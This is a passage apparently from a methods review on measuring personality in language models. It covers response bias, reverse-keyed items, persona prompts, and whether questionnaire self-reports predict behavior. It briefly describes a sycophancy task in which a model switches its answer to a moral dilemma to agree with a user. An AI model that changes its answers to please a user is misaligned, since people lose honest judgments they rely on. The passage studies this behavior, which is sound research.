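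Self-reports may therefore correlate with the judges' ratings for another reason. For example, the judges and the models they rated could have learned similar standards for how a helpful assistant sounds, and these may differ from what people find responsive. Contreras checked whether the judges simply gave higher ratings to long or heavily formatted replies. When he adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to .67.

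The evidence for a shared component is still weak. With only 25 models, the interval for the difference between the observed correlation and the calculated minimum runs from −.36 to +.07, so there may be no shortfall. A direct test of .53 against .18 gives $p$ = .04, but this is one of five traits, and the p-value is not corrected for multiple comparisons.

A researcher who relied only on model judges would have reported a validity correlation of .53 for responsiveness. Model judges can also differ from people on more concrete traits. Their ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with word count, about twice the correlation for people's ratings.

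### Separating a trait from a response bias

Models can also differ in how they use an answer scale. Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, which is a response bias toward the high end of the scale.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the variation between models comes from such biases. They gave 29 instruments to 56 models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary. Five instruments were the scales of a 300-item Big Five inventory, which measures the standard human personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24 came from a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people to the personality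 inventory and from 1,507 people to the risk instruments.

The method relies on reverse-keyed items. Let $\theta$ be a model's trait level in points on the answer scale, $b$ its response bias and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Apart from chance error, the model answers a forward-keyed item with $\theta + b$. On a reverse-keyed item, the trait level is reflected about the midpoint but the bias stays the same, so the answer is $2m - \theta + b$.

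On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a model with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool." A model with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. If the questionnaire contained only items like the first, the two models would get the same score.

Now let $F$ be a model's average answer to the forward-keyed items and $R$ its average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any recoding. Across models, their covariance is

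$$\text{Cov}(F, R) = \text{Cov}(\theta + b,\; 2m - \theta + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The constant $2m$ does not affect the covariance, and the two terms that combine $\theta$ with $b$ cancel. If models differ mainly in the trait, the covariance is negative, because models with high averages on the forward items have low averages on the reverse items. If they differ mainly in bias, the covariance is positive.

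To calculate a percentage, Meyer and colleagues also assume that trait and bias are uncorrelated. Both averages then have the variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so their correlation $\rho$ is the difference between the two variances divided by their sum. Rearranging gives the share of variance due to bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

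Five of the models had given the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations among models were .55 to .74, which still implies that bias made up about 78–87% of the variation. The bias itself may not be large, because the models had similar trait scores, most of them near the midpoint, and even a moderate bias can dominate when trait differences are small. The remaining 10–19% may not be personality either. If developers train a model to seem agreeable, it will endorse statements about kindness and reject statements about unkindness, and this consistent pattern will count as a trait.

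Larger open-weight models had only slightly less bias, and the relation with size was not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models scored .23 on an index of average bias across instruments with both kinds of item, compared with .48 for open-weight models and .09 for the average person. Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the pattern.

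### What response bias does to a validity correlation

Suppose two questionnaires measure unrelated traits and contain only forward-keyed items, and response bias accounts for 85% of the variance in scores on each. If each model has the same bias on both, the scores correlate at .85. If one questionnaire has only reverse-keyed items instead, the correlation is −.85 after the usual recoding. If half the items on each questionnaire are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels and the correlation is zero.

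For the same reason, bias makes items within a questionnaire correlate with each other. Across their 29 instruments, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items after recoding, which was −.95 for models and −.41 for people. For models, instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of .85 to .96, which researchers would normally regard as very good, while the average correlation between items was close to zero on instruments with balanced items.

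The same thing seems to have happened when Contreras gave his 25 models a standard Big Five questionnaire. The extraversion scale had an alpha of .17, which rose to .93 when he used only the forward-keyed items. He kept the shorter version, and its correlation of .53 with boldness was the strongest between any of his five traits and the Big Five. Boldness also has few reverse-keyed items, so a response bias affecting both scales could have produced this correlation. The correlation could also be due to chance, because it was the largest of 25 and none was significant after correction.

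A questionnaire score usually correlates less strongly with behavior than the trait does. If only 15% of the variance in the score comes from the trait, the score correlates with the trait at √.15 = .39. If the trait correlates with behavior at .50, the score will correlate with behavior at .39 × .50 = .19. Balanced items would raise this correlation to .50, apart from the effect of chance error.

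Response biases can also affect behavioral tasks. If the riskier of two lotteries is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will look like a risk-taker. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable from one questionnaire to another, and from one task to another, than between questionnaires and tasks. This alone could make questionnaires correlate with one another but fail to predict behavior in tasks, a pattern that many studies of models report.

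It's less clear how much response bias contributed to the low correlations with human ratings in the 25-model study. Models in that study wrote their replies freely, so a bias toward certain numbers or letters would affect only the questionnaire. On average, forward and reverse items on each of the five scales differed by at most 0.22 points. But large biases could cancel out in that average if some models lean toward high answers and others toward low ones. Contreras has released all his data, so anyone can apply the forward–reverse test to his scales.

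### Do models differ enough?

Zierahn and colleagues had the largest sample, with 244 models. They first checked whether Big Five items made sense for models, and found that the original items did not describe models adequately but some adapted ones did. Even with the questionnaire they judged best, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of .92 or more. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, a questionnaire whose traits overlap this much fails even if its scores predict behavior, because researchers couldn't tell which trait was responsible.

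Three percent of the variance is a small share, but averaging over many items can make small differences measurable. If three percent were the share for a single answer, and the rest were noise independent across items, a 60-item scale would have a reliability of about .65. Response bias is not independent across items, because it moves many answers in the same direction. Adding more forward-keyed items would therefore measure the bias more precisely along with the trait.

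Other questionnaires separate models much more clearly, though not necessarily on the traits they are named after. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, 50 models answered 45 questionnaires on subjects as varied as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it at more than .50 in either direction. Models at one end of this dimension more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily experiences and tended less towards socially desirable answers. Two of these questionnaires could therefore correlate strongly across models because both reflect how readily a model claims to have an inner life.

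In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) turned this finding into a questionnaire for models. They reanalyzed the answers of the 50 models and found that the single dimension split into two. One, here called "distress", concerns distress, loss of control and personal flaws. The other, here called "warmth", concerns warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. For each dimension, they wrote three versions of a 24-item scale. The first version used original questionnaire items, the second paraphrased them, and the third expressed the same ideas through different examples.

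Across 41 models, different versions of the same scale correlated at .84 on average, while distress and warmth scores correlated at .27. When the models answered the original items again after eight months, their new scores correlated at .93 with their earlier ones. So the differences between models persist when the wording changes, which most questionnaires for models have not shown.

### Stable differences and response bias

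These results at first seem hard to reconcile with the 81–90%, especially because 20 of the 24 items on each scale are forward-keyed. The correlation of .27 between warmth and distress scores suggests that response bias common to both scales is present but doesn't explain most of the .84 agreement among the three versions of the distress scale. Bias could make those versions agree, but because the warmth scale has the same mix of items, bias should also make warmth and distress scores agree closely, unless a strong negative relationship between the two traits hides its effect.

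Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical person would. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models with the lowest distress scores endorsed the distress items at .19 when answering as themselves and at .47 when answering as a person. A model that just tended to choose low numbers would have chosen low numbers both times. Scores for the quarter with the highest distress hardly changed, from .54 to .58.

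The two studies also used different instruments and models. Meyer and colleagues used instruments designed to measure differences between people, and mostly tested open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. Plisiecki and colleagues built their scales around differences they had already seen between models, and tested 41 assistants available through online services, including many of the largest models. Big Five scores could therefore mostly reflect response bias even if models differ reliably in their self-reported feelings.

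*Machine individuality* also supports a middle position. Individual models' reactions to particular words made up 16.9% of the variance in its word ratings, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. So models can differ in more than their use of the scale, but the size of that difference depends on the question.

Response bias still matters for the distress and warmth scales. In a larger sample of open-weight models, both scores correlated at about .6 with a measure of the tendency to agree with everything. Adjusting for that measure reduced the correlation between distress and warmth from .36 to .03. The measure has only four items, so the adjustment is rough.

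Stable scores also do not necessarily predict behavior. Plisiecki and colleagues did not test whether they do, and limit their claims to how models present themselves. A model may deny distress because its developer trained it to, and that training may not change how it behaves in other tasks.

### What varies when models vary

The larger sample shows some of the reasons models differ. It contained 206 open-weight models from 11 organizations, and 183 of the models gave enough valid answers to score. Some were base models, which have only been trained to predict text, and others had been post-trained to become assistants. In 67 cases, Plisiecki and colleagues could compare a base model with its post-trained version.

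| Scale | Training stage | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Base | .27 | .43 | .58 |
| Distress | Post-trained | .34 | .48 | .59 |
| Warmth | Base | .28 | .47 | .58 |
| Warmth | Post-trained | .56 | .66 | .75 |

Post-training raised the warmth score in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of .20. A base model at the 90th percentile scores about the same as a post-trained model at the 10th, so the two groups barely overlap. Zierahn and colleagues similarly found that post-training moved Big Five scores toward socially desirable traits.

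The average distress score rose by only .04, but individual models' scores sometimes changed by a large amount. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score fell from .47 to .08, while some other models' scores rose by almost as much.

Larger models also had lower distress scores, though apparently only after post-training. The correlation between distress scores and the number of parameters was −.42 among post-trained models and +.11 among base models. When Plisiecki and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same series and generation, larger post-trained models still had lower scores in 11 of 14 groups, which suggests that the relation isn't just an effect of newer models being larger. They had not predicted this relation before seeing the data, so it needs a test on new models.

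A model's developer explains less of the variation in scores than one might expect. Models from the same series resembled one another, and series membership accounted for 16–22% of the variance. But *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* found large differences within companies. On the paper's main dimension, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models; the highest score was 8.05. Contreras found no reliable differences in self-report by region, size group or type of architecture, but with 25 models he could only have detected large ones.

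Capability is harder to isolate, because it tends to rise with size and with better post-training. It can affect both measures in a validity correlation. A weak model may answer a questionnaire mostly from response bias and also play a card game badly because it doesn't follow the rules. If both problems raise its risk-taking scores, self-rated and observed risk-taking will correlate across models that differ only in capability.

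### How a mixed sample can create a correlation

Combining base and post-trained models can produce a substantial correlation between measures that are unrelated within each group. If each measure's within-group differences have nothing to do with the other's, and post-training raises both, the correlation in the combined sample is

$$r = \sqrt{p_X \, p_Y}$$

where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the proportions of variance in the two measures that training stage explains.

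In Plisiecki and colleagues' sample, training stage and size together explained 47% of the variance in warmth scores, and stage explained most of it. Suppose that stage alone explains 45%, and that a researcher also has people rate how friendly each model's replies sound. Training stage might explain 80% of the variance in those ratings, because base models often continue a text when they should be answering it. Suppose also that self-rated warmth and rated friendliness are unrelated among base models and among assistants. The correlation across all the models would then be √(.45 × .80) = .60, but the questionnaire would not help anyone choose the friendlier of two assistants. If post-training raised one measure and lowered the other, the correlation would be −.60.

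Model size can also produce a correlation between two measures among post-trained models, though a weaker one. Distress scores correlate at −.42 with size. If a behavioral measure of recklessness correlated at −.50 with size, size alone would produce a correlation of .42 × .50 = .21 between distress and recklessness. A researcher can adjust for size, or compare larger and smaller models from the same series.

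Adjusting isn't always right, because post-training gives assistants many of their lasting tendencies, and researchers may want to measure the differences it creates. For someone choosing between assistants, it makes sense to leave out base models and keep every difference among the rest. Base models are essential, though, to test whether a questionnaire detects the effects of post-training.

Contreras tested systems that people use, so his results apply directly to buyers, who for now should not rely on a model's description of its own caution. It is less clear from his results why the self-reports fail, since response bias, question format and a behavioral test with few relevant requests could all have contributed.

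Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can rule out some of the other explanations for a correlation across models. A researcher would correlate the change in self-report within each pair with the change in behavior, which would hold size and initial training data constant within the pair. So far, Plisiecki and colleagues have only correlated changes between their two self-report scales, distress and warmth. The correlation was .26, and about zero after adjusting for changes in the tendency to agree.

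Their pairs also differ in how the models gave their answers. Base models can't reliably follow a chat format, so the researchers forced them to choose a number from the scale, while post-trained models answered in the usual way. Some developers publish versions from partway through post-training. Comparing those with the finished assistants would largely avoid the change of format, and researchers could give both the same behavioral tests.

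## Prompt wording and short biographies as simulated respondents

A researcher who compares models can use only those that developers have released, but a single model can answer the same questionnaire under thousands of different prompts. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues varied the prompts to run the standard validity checks of human psychology on each of 18 models separately. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

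### Making 1,250 respondents from one model

Each prompt began with an instruction to respond in a way that matches a description, followed by a biography of a few sentences. One biography describes a person who likes gardening, photography, travel and baking pies. A phrase such as "Thinking about the statement" came next, then a questionnaire item and the answer scale.

Serapio-García and colleagues took 50 biographies from an existing collection of dialogues and wrote five introductory phrases and five versions of the answer scale. They treated each of the 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations as one respondent.

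Every respondent answered 419 items, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. The items came from a 300-item Big Five inventory, a 44-item Big Five inventory, and scales for related matters such as mood, aggression and creativity. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt, so no answer could influence a later one. They also took the most probable answer instead of sampling, so nearly all the variation in scores comes from the prompts.

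Every test used the same 1,250 combinations. The answer scales had to differ because respondents rate how accurate a statement is on the long inventory and how far they agree with it on the short one, but each version of the scale for one test had a counterpart for the other. A respondent's extraversion score on the long test can therefore be paired with the same respondent's score on the short one. Repeated runs at fixed settings provide no such link between scores on the two tests.

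The table shows the average correlations between the two inventories for some of the models. The averages for correlations between different traits use absolute values, because neuroticism tends to correlate negatively with the other four traits.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | .00 | .03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .20 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .46 |
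| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required an average correlation of at least .60 for the same trait, and a gap of at least .40 between the two columns. GPT-4o meets both conditions. GPT-3.5 Turbo fails the second, although its two extraversion scores, for example, correlate strongly. The base version of Llama 2 70B fails both. Its answers to items on the same scale hardly correlate, so its scores on two tests of the same trait can't correlate much either. The chat version has the same number of parameters but reaches about .80 for the same trait, so post-training matters more than size here.

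### Characters and wordings

The 1,250 respondents come from 50 short biographies, each used 25 times with small changes in the text around the item. Not all of the biographies are distinct. Two describe a widow who wants to be a famous photographer, in nearly the same words, and two describe a man called Tom who likes Italian food.

A correlation of .28 would have a 95% interval from .23 to .33 if the 1,250 respondents were independent, but from about zero to .52 if there were only 50 independent cases. With 50 cases, a correlation of .90 would still have an interval from .83 to .94. This objection therefore doesn't undermine the strong models' results, but the p-values that Serapio-García and colleagues report are calculated as if there were 1,250 independent cases, which makes the weaker results look more certain than they are.

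A high correlation can also come from two places. The tests may agree about which characters are extraverted, or a change of wording may shift both tests in the same direction whoever the character is. Let $s$ be the share of the variance in scores that lies between biographies, and suppose it is the same for both tests. Let $r_b$ be the correlation between the biographies' average scores, and $r_w$ the correlation across the 25 wordings within a biography. Then

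$$r = s\,r_b + (1-s)\,r_w$$

Suppose that biographies account for 90% of the variance in each test's scores and prompt wordings account for the other 10%. If the two tests correlate at .95 across biographies and .45 across wordings, their overall correlation is (.90 × .95) + (.10 × .45) = .90. The overall correlation is also .90 if biographies account for only 20% of the variance and the tests correlate at .50 across biographies but perfectly across wordings.

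Researchers can tell these cases apart without running the model again by pairing each long-test score with a short-test score for the same biography but a different phrase and answer scale. The correlation would be about .86 in the first case and .10 in the second. Serapio-García and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could do this for all 18 models.

The first case is much more likely for the strong models. A wording that moves every answer up or down would also raise the correlations between different traits, but for GPT-4o these are less than half as high as the correlations for the same trait. Serapio-García and colleagues also judged the scores stable enough across wordings to use only one in their later experiments.

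### What the model knows about people

Re-pairing the scores keeps the biography the same on both tests, so the model can infer the same things from it each time. Some biographies state a trait almost outright. One character is usually very shy, one rarely goes out because of depression and anxiety, and one says that people notice how organized she is. A model that associates "shy" with low extraversion will give that character a low extraversion score on any questionnaire. The model has to guess the traits of the gardener who bakes pies, but the two tests will still agree if it makes the same guess on both.

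Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, examined how far such inference can go, using 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven questionnaires on subjects including empathy, mood, loneliness and life satisfaction. Each prompt gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer an item from another as that student would. They used each of the seven questionnaires in the prompt in turn. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

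Hsu and colleagues correlated the models' answers with the students' real scores, and compared the results with the correlations among the students' own scores. The larger models reproduced the human pattern well. For the largest assistant, Qwen 14B Instruct, the two sets of correlations agreed at .81. The model exaggerated the differences between correlations, with a slope of 1.53, so where two human correlations differed by .20, the model's differed by about .31. The smallest models understated these differences, with slopes near 0.5.

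Noise in the students' answers weakens the human correlations, which could explain part of the exaggeration. When Hsu and colleagues corrected for this noise using the seven whole questionnaires, slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. The same correction on 16 subscales gave slopes below 1. They attributed this to subscales with only two items, whose reliability is hard to estimate, and when they kept only the most reliable subscales, the slopes rose above 1 again. So it's somewhat uncertain whether the models overstate the true relations between traits or only the observed ones.

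The models didn't need a personality of their own to produce these correlations, because they were answering for someone else and had learned enough about people to infer loneliness from life satisfaction. Copying from the prompt doesn't explain the result, since the models did no better on pairs of subscales from the same questionnaire than on pairs from different ones. Inferring a person's extraversion twice from the same biography should be easier than inferring one trait from another, so such knowledge could explain a correlation of .90 between two extraversion tests. However, the prompts contained much more information than a short biography. The experiment also shows that models can make such inferences, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o did so for the 50 characters.

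Hsu and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations reflected the relations between traits. For each of 16 subscales, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations under a prompt with the lowest possible answers from those under a prompt with the highest. They then compared the similarities between these directions with the human correlations. The two patterns correlated at .66 in Qwen 14B Instruct but only .13 in the base version. Yet the base version's answers also exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28. A model's answers can therefore show strong correlations between traits even when its directions barely match the human pattern, and Hsu and colleagues do not claim that the internal pattern causes the answers in models where the two do match.

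On questionnaires, a simulated character's extraversion seems to be the same thing as the model's knowledge of how such a person would answer. But a trait should also affect what the character does, and a model may know how an agreeable person fills in a form without making the character act agreeably. Gregory Serapio-García says similarly in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that a chatbot can report that it is very agreeable and then act aggressively in a task under the same prompts.

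### High agreement without five factors

If a model's knowledge of people is good, its characters should also differ in the way people do. In people, answers to Big Five items form five groups, one for each trait. Sühr and colleagues looked for these groups in their sets of 100 questionnaires from Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In two of the three settings, the models answered as personas, with either a separate conversation for each item or one conversation for the whole questionnaire. The third setting used seeded first answers instead of personas.

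None of the models produced the five groups in any setting. In people, reverse-keyed items also separate cleanly from forward-keyed ones. Among the models, only GPT-4 showed some of this separation.

Sühr and colleagues also measured how strongly the three models tended to agree with opposite statements without a persona. On a different questionnaire, they recoded the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from that of the forward-keyed items, which gives twice the response bias. The difference was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, so the biases were 0.3 and 0.75 on a five-point scale. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people.

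The next table shows the reliability of the persona questionnaires and the fit of the five-factor model. The fit index measures how closely the correlations among items match those the model predicts. A value near 1 means a close match, and researchers usually want at least .95.

| Respondents | Average alpha | Fit of five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with personas | .94 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 with personas | .72 | .36 |
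| GPT-4 with personas | .92 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .71 |

These results are for whole questionnaires answered in one conversation; the fit was slightly worse when the language models answered items separately. The figure of .71 for people also falls far short of the .95 threshold, so people are a fairer comparison than the threshold, although their figure comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. Fit also tends to look worse with many items and only 100 cases. But a more detailed statistical model, which divides each trait into three narrower ones and was fitted to each trait separately, raised the fit to .90 for people and left GPT-4 at .55. GPT-4's characters therefore do seem to differ from one another in a different way than people do.

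Alpha can be high in spite of this because it depends only on the number of items and on how strongly items of the same scale correlate. For $k$ items with equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

The long inventory has 60 items per trait, so an average correlation of just .14 between items gives an alpha of .91. Alpha does not depend on correlations with items from other scales. If extraversion items correlate as strongly with agreeableness items as with each other, alpha for extraversion does not change, but a factor analysis will no longer find two traits.

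The same is true of agreement between two tests. Suppose models portray some characters as well-adjusted and others as troubled, and this general impression raises extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness and lowers neuroticism. If the impression accounts for 90% of the variance in every score, two extraversion tests will correlate at .90, and so will an extraversion test and an agreeableness test.

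Real models fall between this extreme and having five separate traits. GPT-4o's averages of .90 and .42 would result if 42% of the variance in each score came from a general impression, 48% from the particular trait, and 10% from neither. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with .84 and .55, the general impression would account for 55% and the particular trait for only 29%. The same averages could also arise if traits overlapped in pairs, without one impression behind them all. But a correlation of .84 between two extraversion tests doesn't show that the tests mostly measure extraversion.

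Serapio-García and colleagues regarded factor analysis as unsuitable for their data because their respondents were repeated copies of the same characters with changed instructions, not a random sample of individuals. They also argued that checking the factors is unnecessary if a test agrees with other tests of the same trait and differs enough from tests of other traits. They still ran an exploratory analysis, "with great caution," in which more than 72% of items belonged to the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and fewer than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. Even for GPT-4o, the factor that best matched extraversion correlated at only .41 with the ordinary extraversion score.

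Whether this matters depends on how researchers use the scores. The agreement between a long questionnaire and a short one is enough to decide whether the short one can replace it. Researchers also need the factors if they want to claim that the characters differ in extraversion, and not just in how pleasant or healthy they seem.

### Assigning the trait levels

The 50 biographies leave a character's traits mostly to chance. In their next experiments, Serapio-García and colleagues specified the traits in the prompt. They compiled 104 adjectives in pairs such as "silent" and "talkative," and used qualifiers to make nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative." Each prompt set one trait to one level. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts.

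In 11 of the 12 models tested, questionnaire scores followed the assigned level closely, with rank correlations averaging at least .80. The models differed more in how far the scores moved. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical score of Flan-PaLM 540B rose by 3.67 points between the lowest and highest level, out of a possible 4, while that of Mistral 7B Instruct rose by 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

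The researchers then had the largest model of each family write social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts and used an existing tool to estimate personality from the text. Questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. They conclude that the questionnaires predict personality in a model's text better than in a person's.

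The comparison is unfair because few people are extremely silent or extremely talkative. If two measures each have an error variance of 1 and share no influence other than the trait, their correlation is $\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+1)$. This equals .38 when the trait variance is 0.61 and .67 when it is 2.03. A trait standard deviation only 1.8 times as large among the characters as among people would therefore explain the whole difference, with no improvement in either measure.

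The prompts behind the posts and the questionnaire answers also share the same adjectives. The most frequent words in Flan-PaLM 540B's posts included "happy" at the lowest level of neuroticism and "depressed" and "nervous" at the highest, and all three are on the list of adjectives for that trait. If a prompt calls a character nervous and the character's post then contains the word, the tool that scores the post may be detecting repetition. How much personas change a model's behavior in tasks where the prompt contains no such words is a separate question.

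De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, chose their personas to make responses vary as much as possible. They wanted to train a program to estimate questionnaire scores from text, which requires a wide range of both scores and text. Each persona had a random age, gender, occupation and family income, and a low, medium or high level of each Big Five trait. Half of the personas had no mental health problem, 20% had depression, 20% had anxiety and 10% had stress.

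This design changes the relations between traits as well as their range. The researchers drew the Big Five levels independently, so the assigned traits are unrelated, while in people they correlate weakly. Measures of different traits will therefore tend to look more distinct than they do in people. The mental health labels are negatively correlated because they exclude one another. Depression and anxiety each have a probability of .2, so their covariance is 0 − .2 × .2 = −.04, each variance is .2 × .8 = .16, and the correlation is −.25. Perfect tests of depression and anxiety that measured only these labels would also correlate at −.25. In people, depression and anxiety often occur together, and the surveys from which De Duro and colleagues took their percentages reported overlapping groups.

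Prompt wording can also make scores on different traits correlate. In the list of 104 adjectives, "gloomy" indicates low extraversion and "depressed" indicates high neuroticism, but a character described as gloomy will probably also score high on neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues found that one model's neuroticism and conscientiousness scores changed noticeably when the prompt set a different trait, though less than when it set neuroticism or conscientiousness directly.

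De Duro and colleagues did not use the assigned mental health level as a predictor when they trained their program. The prompt had asked the model to express that level as a score, so using it would have meant predicting the score from "a coarse version of itself." The same concern applies to a validity correlation. If scores on two questionnaires both reflect the level in the prompt, they can correlate strongly even when neither questionnaire has measured anything the researcher didn't put there. The researcher learns that the model understood the instruction and that both questionnaires are sensitive to it.

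Random background details avoid that circularity, but they can also influence the scores. For Qwen-4B-Instruct, one of the models in the same study, age, gender, occupation, family income and parents' education together explained 32% of the variance in life satisfaction, with income the most important. A test of how freely characters spend money might correlate with life satisfaction only because both depend on the income in the prompt.

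Setting explicit trait levels can widen the range only so far. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that models soften characters whose neuroticism is set to the maximum, and that the reliability of the neuroticism scale falls. It suggests that exaggerated traits make the answers inconsistent, but reliability would fall even if the answers stayed just as consistent, because characters all set to the maximum differ little from one another. Preacher and colleagues found this effect in people, with a scale that was reliable in the whole population but unreliable within a single extreme quarter of it.

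Richer descriptions may give a more natural spread of trait scores. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) built personas from interviews designed to bring out personality, and reports that the variation in the simulated data was closer to that in human data. Training can also replace the persona prompt. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) used training instead and reproduced the human five-factor structure on items withheld from training.

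### From characters to the model

GPT-4o's correlation of .90 supports the claim that when it portrays one character as more extraverted than another on the long questionnaire, it usually does so on the short one too. This consistency is useful for simulating survey respondents or creating fictional characters. It is also evidence about the model's abilities, since base models can't achieve it.

To use the questionnaire on GPT-4o itself, one must also assume that its answers without a persona depend on its own trait in the same way as a character's answers depend on the character's trait. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues define it for groups of people, but the definition carries over. If $X$ is the questionnaire score and $T$ the trait, then

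$$P(X \mid T, \text{persona}) = P(X \mid T, \text{no persona})$$

A character and the model itself would then have the same chance of each score whenever they had the same level of the trait.

This assumption may not hold. Developers train assistants to describe themselves in particular ways, for example as careful or as having no feelings, and this training may not affect how the model answers as a character such as a retired accountant. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the assistants with the lowest distress scores endorsed far more distress when they answered as a typical person. The assistants may really have less of whatever the scale measures, so this result alone doesn't violate the assumption, but it shows that an assistant's answers about itself can differ greatly from those it gives as an ordinary character.

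Researchers can test this assumption if they also have a behavioral measure. They would give a model the questionnaire and the behavioral test under many personas and fit a line that predicts behavior from self-rating. Then they would give the model both tests without a persona and check whether its result falls near the line. One model provides only one point without a persona, which could miss the line by chance. But if many models rated themselves as more careful than personas that behaved the same way, the questionnaire would be misleading about the models even though it worked well for the personas.

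## Personas tested against behavior

Researchers can use personas to test a questionnaire against behavior only if the personas change what a model does as well as what it says about itself. Personas clearly affect the text a model writes, as the social media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues collected show, but a model can write in character without making different choices.

### Agreeable in the questionnaire, unchanged in the task

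*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) looked for this difference in 12 assistants. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and one about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep to goals, under a grid of 27 parameter settings. It then completed four behavioral tasks in new conversations at the same settings.

The tasks included the card game and the word-pairing test for stereotypes. In the sycophancy task, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user who favors the opposite answer. The score is the share of answers it changes. In the honesty task, the model answers a knowledge question and rates its confidence, then sees its own answer and rates its confidence again. The two scores for this task measure overconfidence and how much the two ratings differ.

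Without personas, about 24% of the associations between a trait and a behavioral score within a single model were statistically significant. That is well above the 5% expected by chance, but only 52% of the significant associations matched the direction found in research on people. One would expect this many associations, with no consistent direction, if changing the system prompt shifted both scores for reasons unrelated to the trait.

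The personas used trait words, as in "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Han and colleagues wrote them in three styles taken from earlier research and compared them with the default prompts. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts from a model's scores whether a run used the persona. If $p$ is the probability that it did and $z$ is a standardized score, then

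$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta z + \text{controls}$$

For self-rated agreeableness, $\beta$ was between 3.6 and 4.4 depending on the style, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a persona by 37 to 81. For sycophancy, $\beta$ was between −0.05 and 0.32, which multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.38. Self-rated self-regulation strongly predicted a persona described as disciplined and focused ($\beta$ between 2.2 and 2.9), but risk-taking in the card game did not ($\beta$ between −0.14 and 0.20). The version of the study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 also concludes that personas affect self-description much more than behavior.

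The coefficients exaggerate the contrast somewhat. They measure how easily the persona can be identified from a score, which depends on noise as well as the size of the shift, and behavioral scores may be noisier than questionnaire scores. The self-report regression also used six traits together, while the behavioral one used a single score. More seriously, the study compared an agreeable persona only with the default assistant, not with a disagreeable persona. Developers already train assistants to be agreeable, so the models may have behaved that way even without the persona.

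### One conversation or two

Han and colleagues' null results could also come from asking about broad traits, or from asking in a different conversation from the task. Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team, varied both in the 2026 study of 11 models. They kept the four tasks and a grid of 27 settings, and gave the models two kinds of questionnaire. One was a 44-item Big Five inventory. The other followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which a person's attitude, sense of social expectation and sense of control shape an intention, which leads to the act. Items in this second questionnaire name a policy and a task, as in "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently in the Columbia Card Task." In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about .47, while correlations between broad traits and particular behaviors rarely exceed .20.

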